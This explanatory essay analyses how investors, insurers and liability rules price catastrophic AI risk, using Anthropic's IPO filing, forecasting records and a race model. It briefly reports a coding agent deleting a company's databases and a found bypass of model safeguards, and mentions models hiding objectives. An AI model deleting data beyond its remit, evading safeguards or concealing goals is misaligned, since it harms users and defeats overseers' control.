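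Investors get more figures on ordinary business risks. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, partly because it spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that training runs can fail after weeks or months, and that most of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan.

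There are few comparable figures on safety. The September draft gives the share of computing power for AI research that went to safety work during one week in July, about 6%, but not how much Anthropic spends on safety. An investor can work out what would happen to Anthropic if its revenue grew half as fast as expected, but not what would happen if a model hid its objectives.

### Whether the warnings inform buyers

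Experts disagreed about how much weight investors should give the 93 pages. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public. David Hsu of the Wharton School thought Anthropic's case was different because the company was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the AI's abilities could outpace safety. Brian Mulberry, a strategist quoted by Boston 25 News, praised the American system for making companies explain risks clearly to people before they invest their own money.

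The warnings protect Anthropic because, if one of its models causes an expensive accident, the company can show that it warned investors. That protection would be useless if humans went extinct, since nobody would be left to sue. The legal reason to discuss rogue AI is therefore to prepare for lawsuits over accidents that people survive, and mentioning extinction as well takes little extra effort.

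Such warnings can also be good advertising. Boston 25 News suggests that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Investors may conclude that a product so powerful that it could endanger humanity must also be very valuable.

A rough test of whether a warning is informative is whether another company could copy it into its own prospectus. Any AI company could write that a training run might fail or that somebody might misuse its models, but very few could write that they might soon meet their own definition of dramatically faster progress. By this standard, the small November amendment was much more informative to buyers than most of the original section.

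Demand for the shares is poor evidence of whether investors understood the risks. Orders far exceeded the number on offer, so the warnings did not deter many people. But some buyers may have read the risk factors and accepted the danger, some may have thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and some may never have opened the document. The effect of the November amendment is also hard to measure, because Anthropic's shares were not yet trading and technology shares fell sharply three days later.

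The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* quotes Trevor Noren, an analyst at Sage Road Research, on a more practical reason for investors to read the warnings. He argued that, apart from any threat to humanity, misbehaving models might prevent Anthropic from growing. An investor who follows his advice will pay attention only to the safety problems that could slow sales.

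There is some evidence that investors take companies' warnings about AI into account. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have read the warning and allowed for it, or the companies that disclose more may be large and diversified, so that a single incident hardly matters to them.

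A better test would compare how investors react to incidents at the same company before and after it adds a specific warning. Researchers could also give some professional investors a prospectus with the safety warnings and others the same prospectus without them, then ask both groups what they would pay for the shares. If both groups named the same price, the warnings would mainly be protecting the seller.

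### What fund managers say they expect

Bank of America's November survey is more direct evidence of what investors think. Fund managers named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy. The other reported questions that bear on AI were about overinvestment and the likely source of a credit crisis.

All three questions are about money, so a manager who expects AI to kill everyone in 2040 might still name a bubble as the chief risk, because a crash could come sooner. The answers also change quickly. The share of managers who named a bubble had grown by almost half in a month. They are unlikely to have learned that much about AI in that time, and falling stock prices may have influenced them more.

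The result is therefore weak evidence against the claim that investors underestimate the speed of AI progress, and almost no evidence about whether they underestimate the danger. To test either claim, a survey would have to ask different questions, such as when AI will be able to do most of the manager's own job, or how likely AI is to kill at least a billion people by 2050. The first answer could eventually be checked, and the second could at least be compared with what AI researchers say and with how the manager invests her clients' money.

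### Forecasts and outcomes

Most forecasts of AI progress come from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so they are a substitute for missing data on what investors expect. Stock analysts' forecasts of AI revenue and spending would be a closer substitute, because investors trade on them. But these would also be hard to interpret. An analyst who underestimates how much Microsoft will spend on data centres may understand AI well but misjudge how much Microsoft fears falling behind.

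Much of Todd's evidence that almost everyone underestimated AI comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for collecting predictions about AI. He joined in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecasting that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level he had not expected until about 2030. He also forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

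Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a more flattering picture of forecasters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, scored a survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and the forecasts for some other tests were fairly close. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The table combines several of these forecasts with others that Todd collected:

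| Subject | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld score (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | Survey scored by Epoch AI | 62% | 82% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most LEAP forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
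| Length of task that AI completes four times out of five, end of 2026 | Most LEAP forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

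None of these forecasts was too high, but several were close to the actual results. The respondents in Epoch AI's survey expected huge improvements, such as a rise from 24.5% to 60% on OSWorld in a year. Their FrontierMath forecasts were much more accurate than those of most of the LEAP panel, probably because people who answer a survey about AI benchmarks tend to follow AI closely.

The errors were largest in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the proof is correct, the researchers' median date was almost 30 years too late, so an investor who made the same mistake was not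 unusually ignorant.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its earlier pace. He also misread the early scores by expecting each gain to be about as many percentage points as the last. If progress consists of doublings, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Investors could easily make both mistakes when forecasting a fast-growing company's revenue.

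Forecasters who badly underestimated how fast AI would improve made smaller errors about revenue, which matters most to investors. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was too low, but not absurdly so. Todd's median forecast for all frontier developers was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, and he now thinks this may be too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have had a large effect on economic growth or employment.

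No such record exists for forecasts of catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet check Amodei's estimate of 10–25% against what happens, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to check it. If forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on FrontierMath, that is some reason to think they also underestimate dangers that depend on very capable AI. But the danger also depends on how well developers can control AI, which a mathematics test does not measure.

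Some investors expected too much of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Prospective buyers lowered their valuations of the company after seeing its finances. According to thezvi, Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4% when news of its third-quarter revenue came out, and traders already knew the company had been through a difficult few months. Revenue had grown by 47% in three months, so anyone disappointed by it must have expected even more.

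## Why a well-informed investor may still leave catastrophe out of the price

An investor could forecast AI progress perfectly, believe every warning in Anthropic's prospectus, and still want the company to release its next model as soon as possible. Shareholders would get much of the profit from an early release, while other people would bear most of the harm if it went badly wrong. Economists call harm to people outside the transaction that causes it an externality.

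*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes. A driver can refuse to buy from a careless manufacturer again, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to protect her. But a pedestrian she hits was never a customer, and his safety depends much more on lawsuits and regulation. The three authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these incentives seemed weaker for AI than for most products, partly because customers can't judge how safe a model is. They also stressed that companies' owners and managers care about more than profit, so an investor who thinks only about money is a worst case.

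### A release with a 1% chance of disaster

Suppose a developer is worth $1,000 billion, and releasing a model early would add $100 billion to its value. There is a 1% chance that the model instead causes an accident that destroys the company and does $20,000 billion of harm to other people. The shareholders expect to gain

0.99 × $100 billion − 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $89 billion

Society also bears the harm to other people, an expected $200 billion, so its overall expected loss is $111 billion. Both calculations use the same facts, so a shareholder who studies AI safety for a year and concludes that the chance of catastrophe is 1% still has a financial reason to support the release.

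Her expected gain of $89 billion would not change if the accident did ten times as much harm, because her liability is limited. If shareholders had to compensate everyone out of their own savings, they would expect to lose $111 billion, the same as society. Limited liability matters much less for smaller accidents. If the accident did $500 billion of harm and a court made the company pay for all of it, shareholders and society would both expect to gain $94 billion.

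*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who imagines a criminal using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion when Ball wrote. Even at the $1.5 trillion it was worth when it went public, it could pay for less than a third of the damage, and much of that value is hoped-for profits that would probably disappear after such an attack. According to thezvi, the company had $131 billion in hand before it listed.

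In the example, shareholders gain from the release if the chance of an accident is below about 9%, but society gains only if it is below about 0.5%. An investor who believes the chance is 1% when it is really 8% badly underestimates the danger. But if she cares only about money, she should want the release either way, because both figures are below the shareholders' threshold.

These numbers depend on assuming that investors care only about average gains, that waiting removes the danger completely, and that no rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If a rival would do so anyway, holding back might protect nobody. The example also leaves out benefits to customers. If customers would gain more than about $112 billion from having the model sooner, the early release would be good for society too.

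### Investors who own the whole market

A large pension fund may own shares in both the developer and the banks, insurers and property companies that an accident would damage. Suppose half of the outside harm falls on assets that such investors own. An investor who owned the whole market would then expect to lose $11 billion from the release, because her $100 billion share of the harm exceeds the $89 billion gain. She should want the developer to wait even if she cares only about money.

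Universal Asset Owners' *Universal Owners* presents this argument for very diversified investors, known as universal owners. It cites a 2011 analysis by two UN-backed investor initiatives, which found that when one company damages the environment, a diversified investor ends up paying through clean-up costs, insurance premiums, taxes and the price of supplies.

The result for AI is sensitive to the assumptions. The table gives the expected gain or loss in billions of dollars when one assumption changes at a time:

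| Change to the example | Developer's shareholders | Owner of the whole market | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +89 | −11 | −111 |
| The market owner bears a tenth of the outside harm | +89 | +69 | −111 |
| Half of the developer's gain comes from rivals | +89 | −60.5 | −160.5 |
| Other listed companies gain another $50 billion | +89 | +38.5 | −61.5 |
| The chance of an accident is 0.5% | +94.5 | +44.5 | −5.5 |
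| The chance of an accident is 10% | −10 | −1,010 | −2,010 |
| The outside harm is twice as large | +89 | −111 | −311 |

The owner of the whole market opposes the release only if she bears more than 44.5% of the outside harm. In many catastrophes, her share seems likely to be smaller than that. If an engineered pandemic kills ten million people, most of the loss is their lives, which are not part of any fund's portfolio. Diversified investors also profit from fast AI development. According to The New Republic, AI shares accounted for nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026. The argument that diversified investors would oppose a risky release is stronger when developers are mainly taking customers from each other, because an investor who owns all the developers gains nothing when customers switch between them.

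The companies that manage index funds have weaker incentives than the savers whose money they invest. If one managed a tenth of the market and charged 0.05% a year, preventing the release would save its clients $1.1 billion on average but raise its own fees by only about $550,000 a year. The other nine-tenths of the benefit would go to people who invest elsewhere. A serious campaign against one of the largest companies in the index could easily cost more than the extra fees.

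The universal-owner argument has had the most influence on climate issues, and even there the voting record is discouraging. The three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have together done more to defeat environmental resolutions than to pass them, and the resolutions tend to be narrow anyway. *Financing Our Final Hour*, a book chapter on global catastrophic risks, counts investors among the key contributors to such risks, including climate change and nuclear weapons.

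There is little public evidence that large index funds have pressed AI developers about catastrophe. UAO Fiduciary, which writes for such funds, discusses AI as a problem of concentration in index portfolios, and gives the counter-argument that a passive owner is supposed to capture the winners without picking them. Both arguments are about returns. Even if the funds wanted caution, they might not have the votes to impose it on a company that its founders control. An investor powerful enough to make every developer slow down could also discourage them from competing on price, so competition authorities might reasonably object.

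### Short holding periods and rival funds

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that managers are prone to short-termism because they usually hold their positions for a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. If a danger has a 1% chance of causing an accident each year, a manager who ignores it for five years and then leaves has a 95% chance of leaving before an accident happens.

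Short holding periods matter for shareholders only if the next buyer is less well informed. Suppose the 1% risk in the example is spread evenly over five years and an investor plans to sell after one. If the buyers know nothing about the remaining danger, the early release is worth about $98 billion to shareholders like her instead of $89 billion. If the buyers understand the danger, they will pay about $9 billion less for the company, which removes her advantage. Even with uninformed buyers, short holding periods add $9 billion to the shareholders' gain, which is small compared with the $200 billion of expected harm to other people.

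Competition between fund managers may matter more. Suppose AI shares make up 40% of an index and provide three quarters of its 20% rise in a good year. A manager who holds only the other shares makes about 8%, which puts her 12 percentage points behind her rivals. In a disaster where AI shares lose 80% and other shares lose 40%, the index would fall by 56% and her fund by 40%. She would then be 16 points ahead, but her clients would still have lost 40% of their money. If the chance of that disaster is 1% a year, it will probably not happen during her career, and her clients would have earned more elsewhere even though she was right about the danger.

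### Why nobody can hedge against extinction

A manager who fears a disaster that people survive can at least prepare for it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster over the next year in which AI shares lose 80% and other shares lose 30%. Without a disaster, she expects AI shares to rise 12% and other shares 8%. Her average expected return is then 2.8% for AI shares and 4.2% for other shares, so she should sell AI shares. She might also buy government bonds or bet directly on AI shares falling. If enough investors agree with her, AI shares become cheaper relative to other assets.

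If the 10% chance is of human extinction instead, she has no such reason to sell. Every asset is worthless to her if she is dead, and if she survives, AI shares still do better than other shares. She may save less and spend more now, which is how extinction risk could raise interest rates, but no choice of shares protects her. An investor can therefore take extinction seriously and still hold the same portfolio as someone who has never considered it.

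She also cares about staying alive. If she owns $10,000 of the developer's shares, a successful early release earns her $1,000, and few people would accept a 1% chance of death for $1,000. She should oppose the release if she gets to vote on it. But selling her shares hardly affects her chance of dying, because someone else buys them and the company proceeds as planned. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the share price about what the shareholders would like the company to do.

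In a LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one participant says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he didn't want to contribute to existential risk. Other people invested, and the company was worth about 1,500 times as much when it listed. Early shareholders made less than 1,500 times their money because the company issued many new shares along the way, but refusing was still extremely expensive. He also refused because he thought Anthropic wanted the implicit endorsement of people who worried about AI. A respected early investor might have some influence of that kind, but someone who declines to buy a few shares of a listed company has practically none.

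### What insurers will cover

Insurers have more reason than shareholders to think about accidents, because they have to pay if something goes wrong and their premium doesn't grow if the customer becomes hugely valuable. In 2025 and 2026 many of them tried to limit their exposure to AI-related claims.

*The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 ISO, which writes the standard wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) explains that the broadest exclusion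 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of requests. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expected that nobody would know how widely insurers used that option until customers renewed their policies. The law firm Jones Day pointed out in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many existing policies still cover losses from AI. Most of this cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI explicitly.

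Cyber insurers have gone in the opposite direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes policies that now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI, though often only up to a low limit. These policies may also not cover damage done by a company's own AI agent. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. No intruder was involved, so a policy written for break-ins might not pay.

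The available amounts are tiny compared with the harm in the example:

| Insurance | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI claims under a $5 million cyber policy, in an illustration by Infosecurity Magazine | $500,000 |
| Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models | Up to $50 million |
| OpenAI's cover for new AI risks, October 2025 | About $300 million |
| The most that any company can buy from commercial insurers, in Trout's estimate | About $20 billion |
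| All the spare capital of American property and liability insurers | About $1,100 billion |
| Outside harm in the example | $20,000 billion |

The Munich Re figure is from Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, the head of the AI insurer Testudo says the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The OpenAI figure is from The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which reported that OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits, in which case shareholders would be providing the insurance themselves.

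An insurer's risk depends on whether losses happen together as well as on how large they are. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims caused by the same faulty model. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $130 million. If every customer uses the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about 77 times as much money available to survive the bad year.

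Insurers have ordinary reasons to exclude AI risks, such as the rapid growth in AI lawsuits, the lack of past data, and the difficulty of finding out which models a customer uses and how. The new exclusions therefore don't show that insurers expect a catastrophe. An insurer who had no idea how likely one was would refuse to cover it, as would one who thought it likely. Trout also notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so much of the catastrophic risk was already uninsured.

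Insurers that do sell AI policies also avoid most of the catastrophic risk. Munich Re can lose at most $50 million on a policy, whether an accident does $50 million of harm or $20 trillion. Like a shareholder, it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the most it can lose.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has made the strongest objections to the exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*), and the company plans to advise clients to leave insurers that impose the exclusions. Marsh acts for the companies that buy insurance, so one would expect it to want broader cover.

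### Making developers pay

If investors ignore harm to other people, the obvious remedy is to make developers pay for it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules like those for nuclear power. A developer would have to pay for a catastrophe whether or not it had been careless, and nobody else, such as a customer or supplier, would be liable. The law would cap the developer's total liability well above what it could pay by itself, and would require it to buy insurance.

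The main objection is that the largest harms exceed both any company's assets and what insurers can pay. In the example, where the chance of an accident is 1%, the fair premium for $20 billion of compulsory insurance would be $200 million. This would reduce the shareholders' expected gain from $89 billion to $88.8 billion, which is very unlikely to change their minds.

Trout, who now works for an AI insurer, had previously treated developers' inability to pay as the main problem, but he accepts much of this objection in his 2025 article. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He still favours compulsory insurance because, besides charging premiums, insurers can inspect a developer, refuse to cover it until it improves, and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. He recommends an insurer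 that would cover only catastrophes, ideally one that the developers own jointly.

The history of insurance partly supports him. According to CSIS, fire insurers founded the association that writes many American fire codes, and car insurers paid for the institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. AI insurers would have to learn much faster, from accidents that are rarer and potentially much worse.

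Liability works better for accidents that developers can afford. Trout looked at AI start-ups' finances in mid-2025 and thought a $20 billion bill could bankrupt many of them, with Anthropic a possible exception if it raised more money. Before the flotation, Anthropic had more than six times that amount in cash. As developers become richer, they can pay for larger accidents, so their shareholders have more reason to want to prevent them.

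Friedman (2025) proposes making developers collectively liable for catastrophic damage, so that they would share whatever the responsible company could not pay, as he explained on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025). Suppose there are four other developers in the example, each also worth $1,000 billion. Each would expect to lose $10 billion from the early release, which gives them a good reason to watch their rival and complain. But their combined expected loss of $40 billion is less than the $89 billion the rival's shareholders expect to gain, and all five companies together could pay for only a quarter of the harm.

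Personal liability avoids some of this problem, because executives can fear losing their savings even if those savings would compensate hardly anyone. The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety problem that staff reported internally as grounds to deny executives the coverage that normally protects them from personal claims.

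CSIS proposes preparing a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers, similar to the one for nuclear power. This would help compensate victims, but if developers got it for free, they would have no more reason to be careful than before. Trout has suggested that the government charge developers for such cover according to the risk. In the example, a fair charge for all the harm to outsiders would be $200 billion. Shareholders would then expect to lose $111 billion from the early release, the same as society.

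The developer pays the charge before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on the company surviving the accident. It could even discourage a release that might cause extinction, after which nobody would be left to make a claim. But somebody has to estimate the risk first. If the government put the chance of an accident at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would charge $20 billion, and the shareholders would still expect to gain $69 billion from the release.

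## How the need for capital and the fear of falling behind speed up releases

Frontier developers have to order computing power long before they know how well their next model will sell. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Investors provide the money, and the contracts require the company to pay even if demand is low. To cover these payments, it needs revenue, which comes mostly from new models. If a model sells well, the company is worth more and can raise money on better terms to buy more computing power.

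Delaying a release interrupts this cycle, so a developer has a financial reason to release models quickly even if no investor asks it to. It is harder to establish how much this matters compared with fear of rivals, the founders' own beliefs and customer demand for better models.

### From investors' money to the next model

The best evidence concerns the start of the cycle, the need for outside capital. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing power to train and run its models, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its revenue of about $4.6 billion would have covered less than two-thirds of that. Investors eagerly covered the rest. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) reports that a $5 billion funding round that year grew to $13 billion. Without outside money, Anthropic would have had to train smaller models or release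 them later.

The bills have since become much larger. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancellable computing commitments at the end of 2025. By the following autumn, its commitments of all kinds came to $895.4 billion. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate, which is slightly less than the amount due.

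Hindustan Times lists the largest commitments:

| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion |
| Google | About $121 billion |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Amazon | About $110 billion |

Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. Anthropic will owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that Anthropic can end the deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice, so it would owe only about $9 billion more if it left. The Amazon deal lasts until 2036. thezvi quotes a report that most of the cloud contracts are noncancelable and that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of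 actual usage".

Anthropic is in no danger of running out of money soon. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the flotation and accompanying private share sale raised another $107.3 billion, although a small part of that went to the founders and other sellers. It could pay the next year's bill several times over even if it sold nothing. The pressure comes from later years, when Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year if the remaining $825.6 billion fell evenly over nine years. That is 35% more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company therefore has to keep growing, but a delay of a few months would not bankrupt it.

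### Why revenue depends on new models

In its prospectus, Anthropic says that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report the company's view that a developer can stay at the frontier only with a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. These claims are stronger evidence than a critic's opinion because the company can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. However, a company that wanted investors to expect a steady supply of new products would also make these claims.

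Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. This doesn't mean that Anthropic would have lost 80% of its revenue by releasing nothing for six months, because many customers switch from an old model when a new one comes out, and most of them would presumably have kept using the old one otherwise.

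Prices may be a better measure of the pressure. Yeni Şafak cites data from the research firm Morningstar showing that the price of processing text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in 2026. A developer that kept selling the same model at the market price would have needed 34 times as much usage to keep its revenue constant. Developers can charge more for new models until competitors match them. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months.

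PitchBook also argues that customers don't leave as soon as a rival pulls ahead, because they have built Anthropic's coding tool into their own systems. But most customers pay by usage, and five of them provide about a quarter of the revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Many customers have no long-term contract. If one of the five moved half its work to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose about 2.5% of its revenue and still have to pay for the capacity.

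Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and thezvi thinks this is probably because people disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If so, weaker models cost Anthropic money. But Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve that quarter and bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, which is hard to reconcile with losing customers over quality. Perhaps it lost some kinds of work to OpenAI while its remaining customers used Claude much more.

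### What a late model does to the company's value

A fall in revenue hurts profits more when costs are fixed. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. If a delayed model release had cut revenue by 10% and costs had stayed the same, the operating loss would have been $2.3 billion instead of $567 million.

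The effect on the company's value could be far larger. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, or about 22 times its annualized sales. If sales were 10% lower and investors paid the same multiple, the company would be worth $150 billion less. If investors also thought its growth was slowing and paid only 18 times sales, it would be worth $1.1 trillion. To raise $100 billion for more chips, it would then have to sell about 9% of the company instead of just under 7%.

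Meeting a target doesn't end the pressure either, because investors then expect more. Late in 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported that Anthropic hoped for as much as $70 billion in revenue in 2028. Its revenue had almost reached that annual rate by the third quarter of 2026. But by then, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the $2 trillion valuation its owners hoped for depended on revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028.

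OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures are older and less reliable. The Decoder reported that OpenAI needed at least $100 billion of revenue in 2028 to meet investors' expectations, and still planned to lose $47 billion that year. It did not expect to break even until 2030, when it projected revenue of $200 billion. In November 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. At that point OpenAI depended even more than Anthropic on investors continuing to believe it would grow.

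Suppliers who own shares have several reasons to want that growth. Business Standard reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. The two companies also gain as shareholders and suppliers.

Investors don't always push for speed. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that in June 2026 Amazon's chief executive brought the White House a report about a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. The government then restricted access to the models, and Anthropic suspended them worldwide. Amazon's motives are unclear, because it was Anthropic's largest investor but also a competitor and a potential target for hackers.

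### A race between two teams

A developer with no debts and no shareholders might still hurry for fear of losing to a rival. The best-known mathematical model of this is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. They imagine several teams trying to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

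A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 wouldn't care who won, while one with e = 1 would be as unhappy about a rival's safe victory as about a disaster.

Suppose two teams have skill levels of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and e = 1. The weaker team can score 0.5 by taking no precautions, so the stronger team can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without risking a loss. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the stronger team chose 0.4, its score would be 0.4, and the weaker team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.1. The chance of disaster would then be about 90%, but with so much enmity the weaker team would prefer a small chance of winning safely to no chance.

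With less enmity, the weaker team has less reason to gamble. If the gap in skill is Δ, the stronger team can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Investors' money can change the result in several ways:

| Change | Skill of the two teams | e | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Investors fund the weaker team | 0.8 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
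| Investors fund the stronger team | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Investors double the skill of both | 1.6 and 1.0 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The teams own part of each other | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |

Money mainly affects a team's skill, which here means everything that makes the team faster apart from cutting corners, including its chips and staff. Who gets the money matters more than how much there is. When investors put $13 billion into Anthropic in 2025, its revenue was well below OpenAI's. If Anthropic was also behind in skill, the race model implies that their money made the race closer and therefore more dangerous. But the model's result for doubling both teams' skill is hard to believe, because it assumes that well-funded teams don't build more dangerous AI than poorly funded ones.

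Investors can also change enmity (e). Shares make founders and staff richer if their own company wins, and large commitments make losing more costly, so both increase it. Ownership across companies reduces it. At the offer price, Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion, so Google would gain something even if Anthropic beat it.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding teams, or giving them better information about who is ahead, can make a disaster more likely. When each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1 and e = 1, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n if no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If every team knows every team's skill, the winner's safety level is only its lead in skill over the runner-up, which averages 1/(n + 1).

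| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if skill is unknown | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Information about rivals' progress is dangerous because a team that knows it is almost level with another can win by being very slightly less careful. If teams are unsure of their position, the same small cut in safety only slightly improves their chance of winning. Benchmarks and quarterly results help investors compare developers, but they also show each developer how close its rivals are.

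These percentages are not forecasts, because the race model has a single race with a single winner, and every precaution slows a developer down. In practice, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, according to Yeni Şafak. A company that falls behind can therefore expect another chance, which should make skipping precautions less tempting, unless developers believe that one of the coming models will decide the race permanently.

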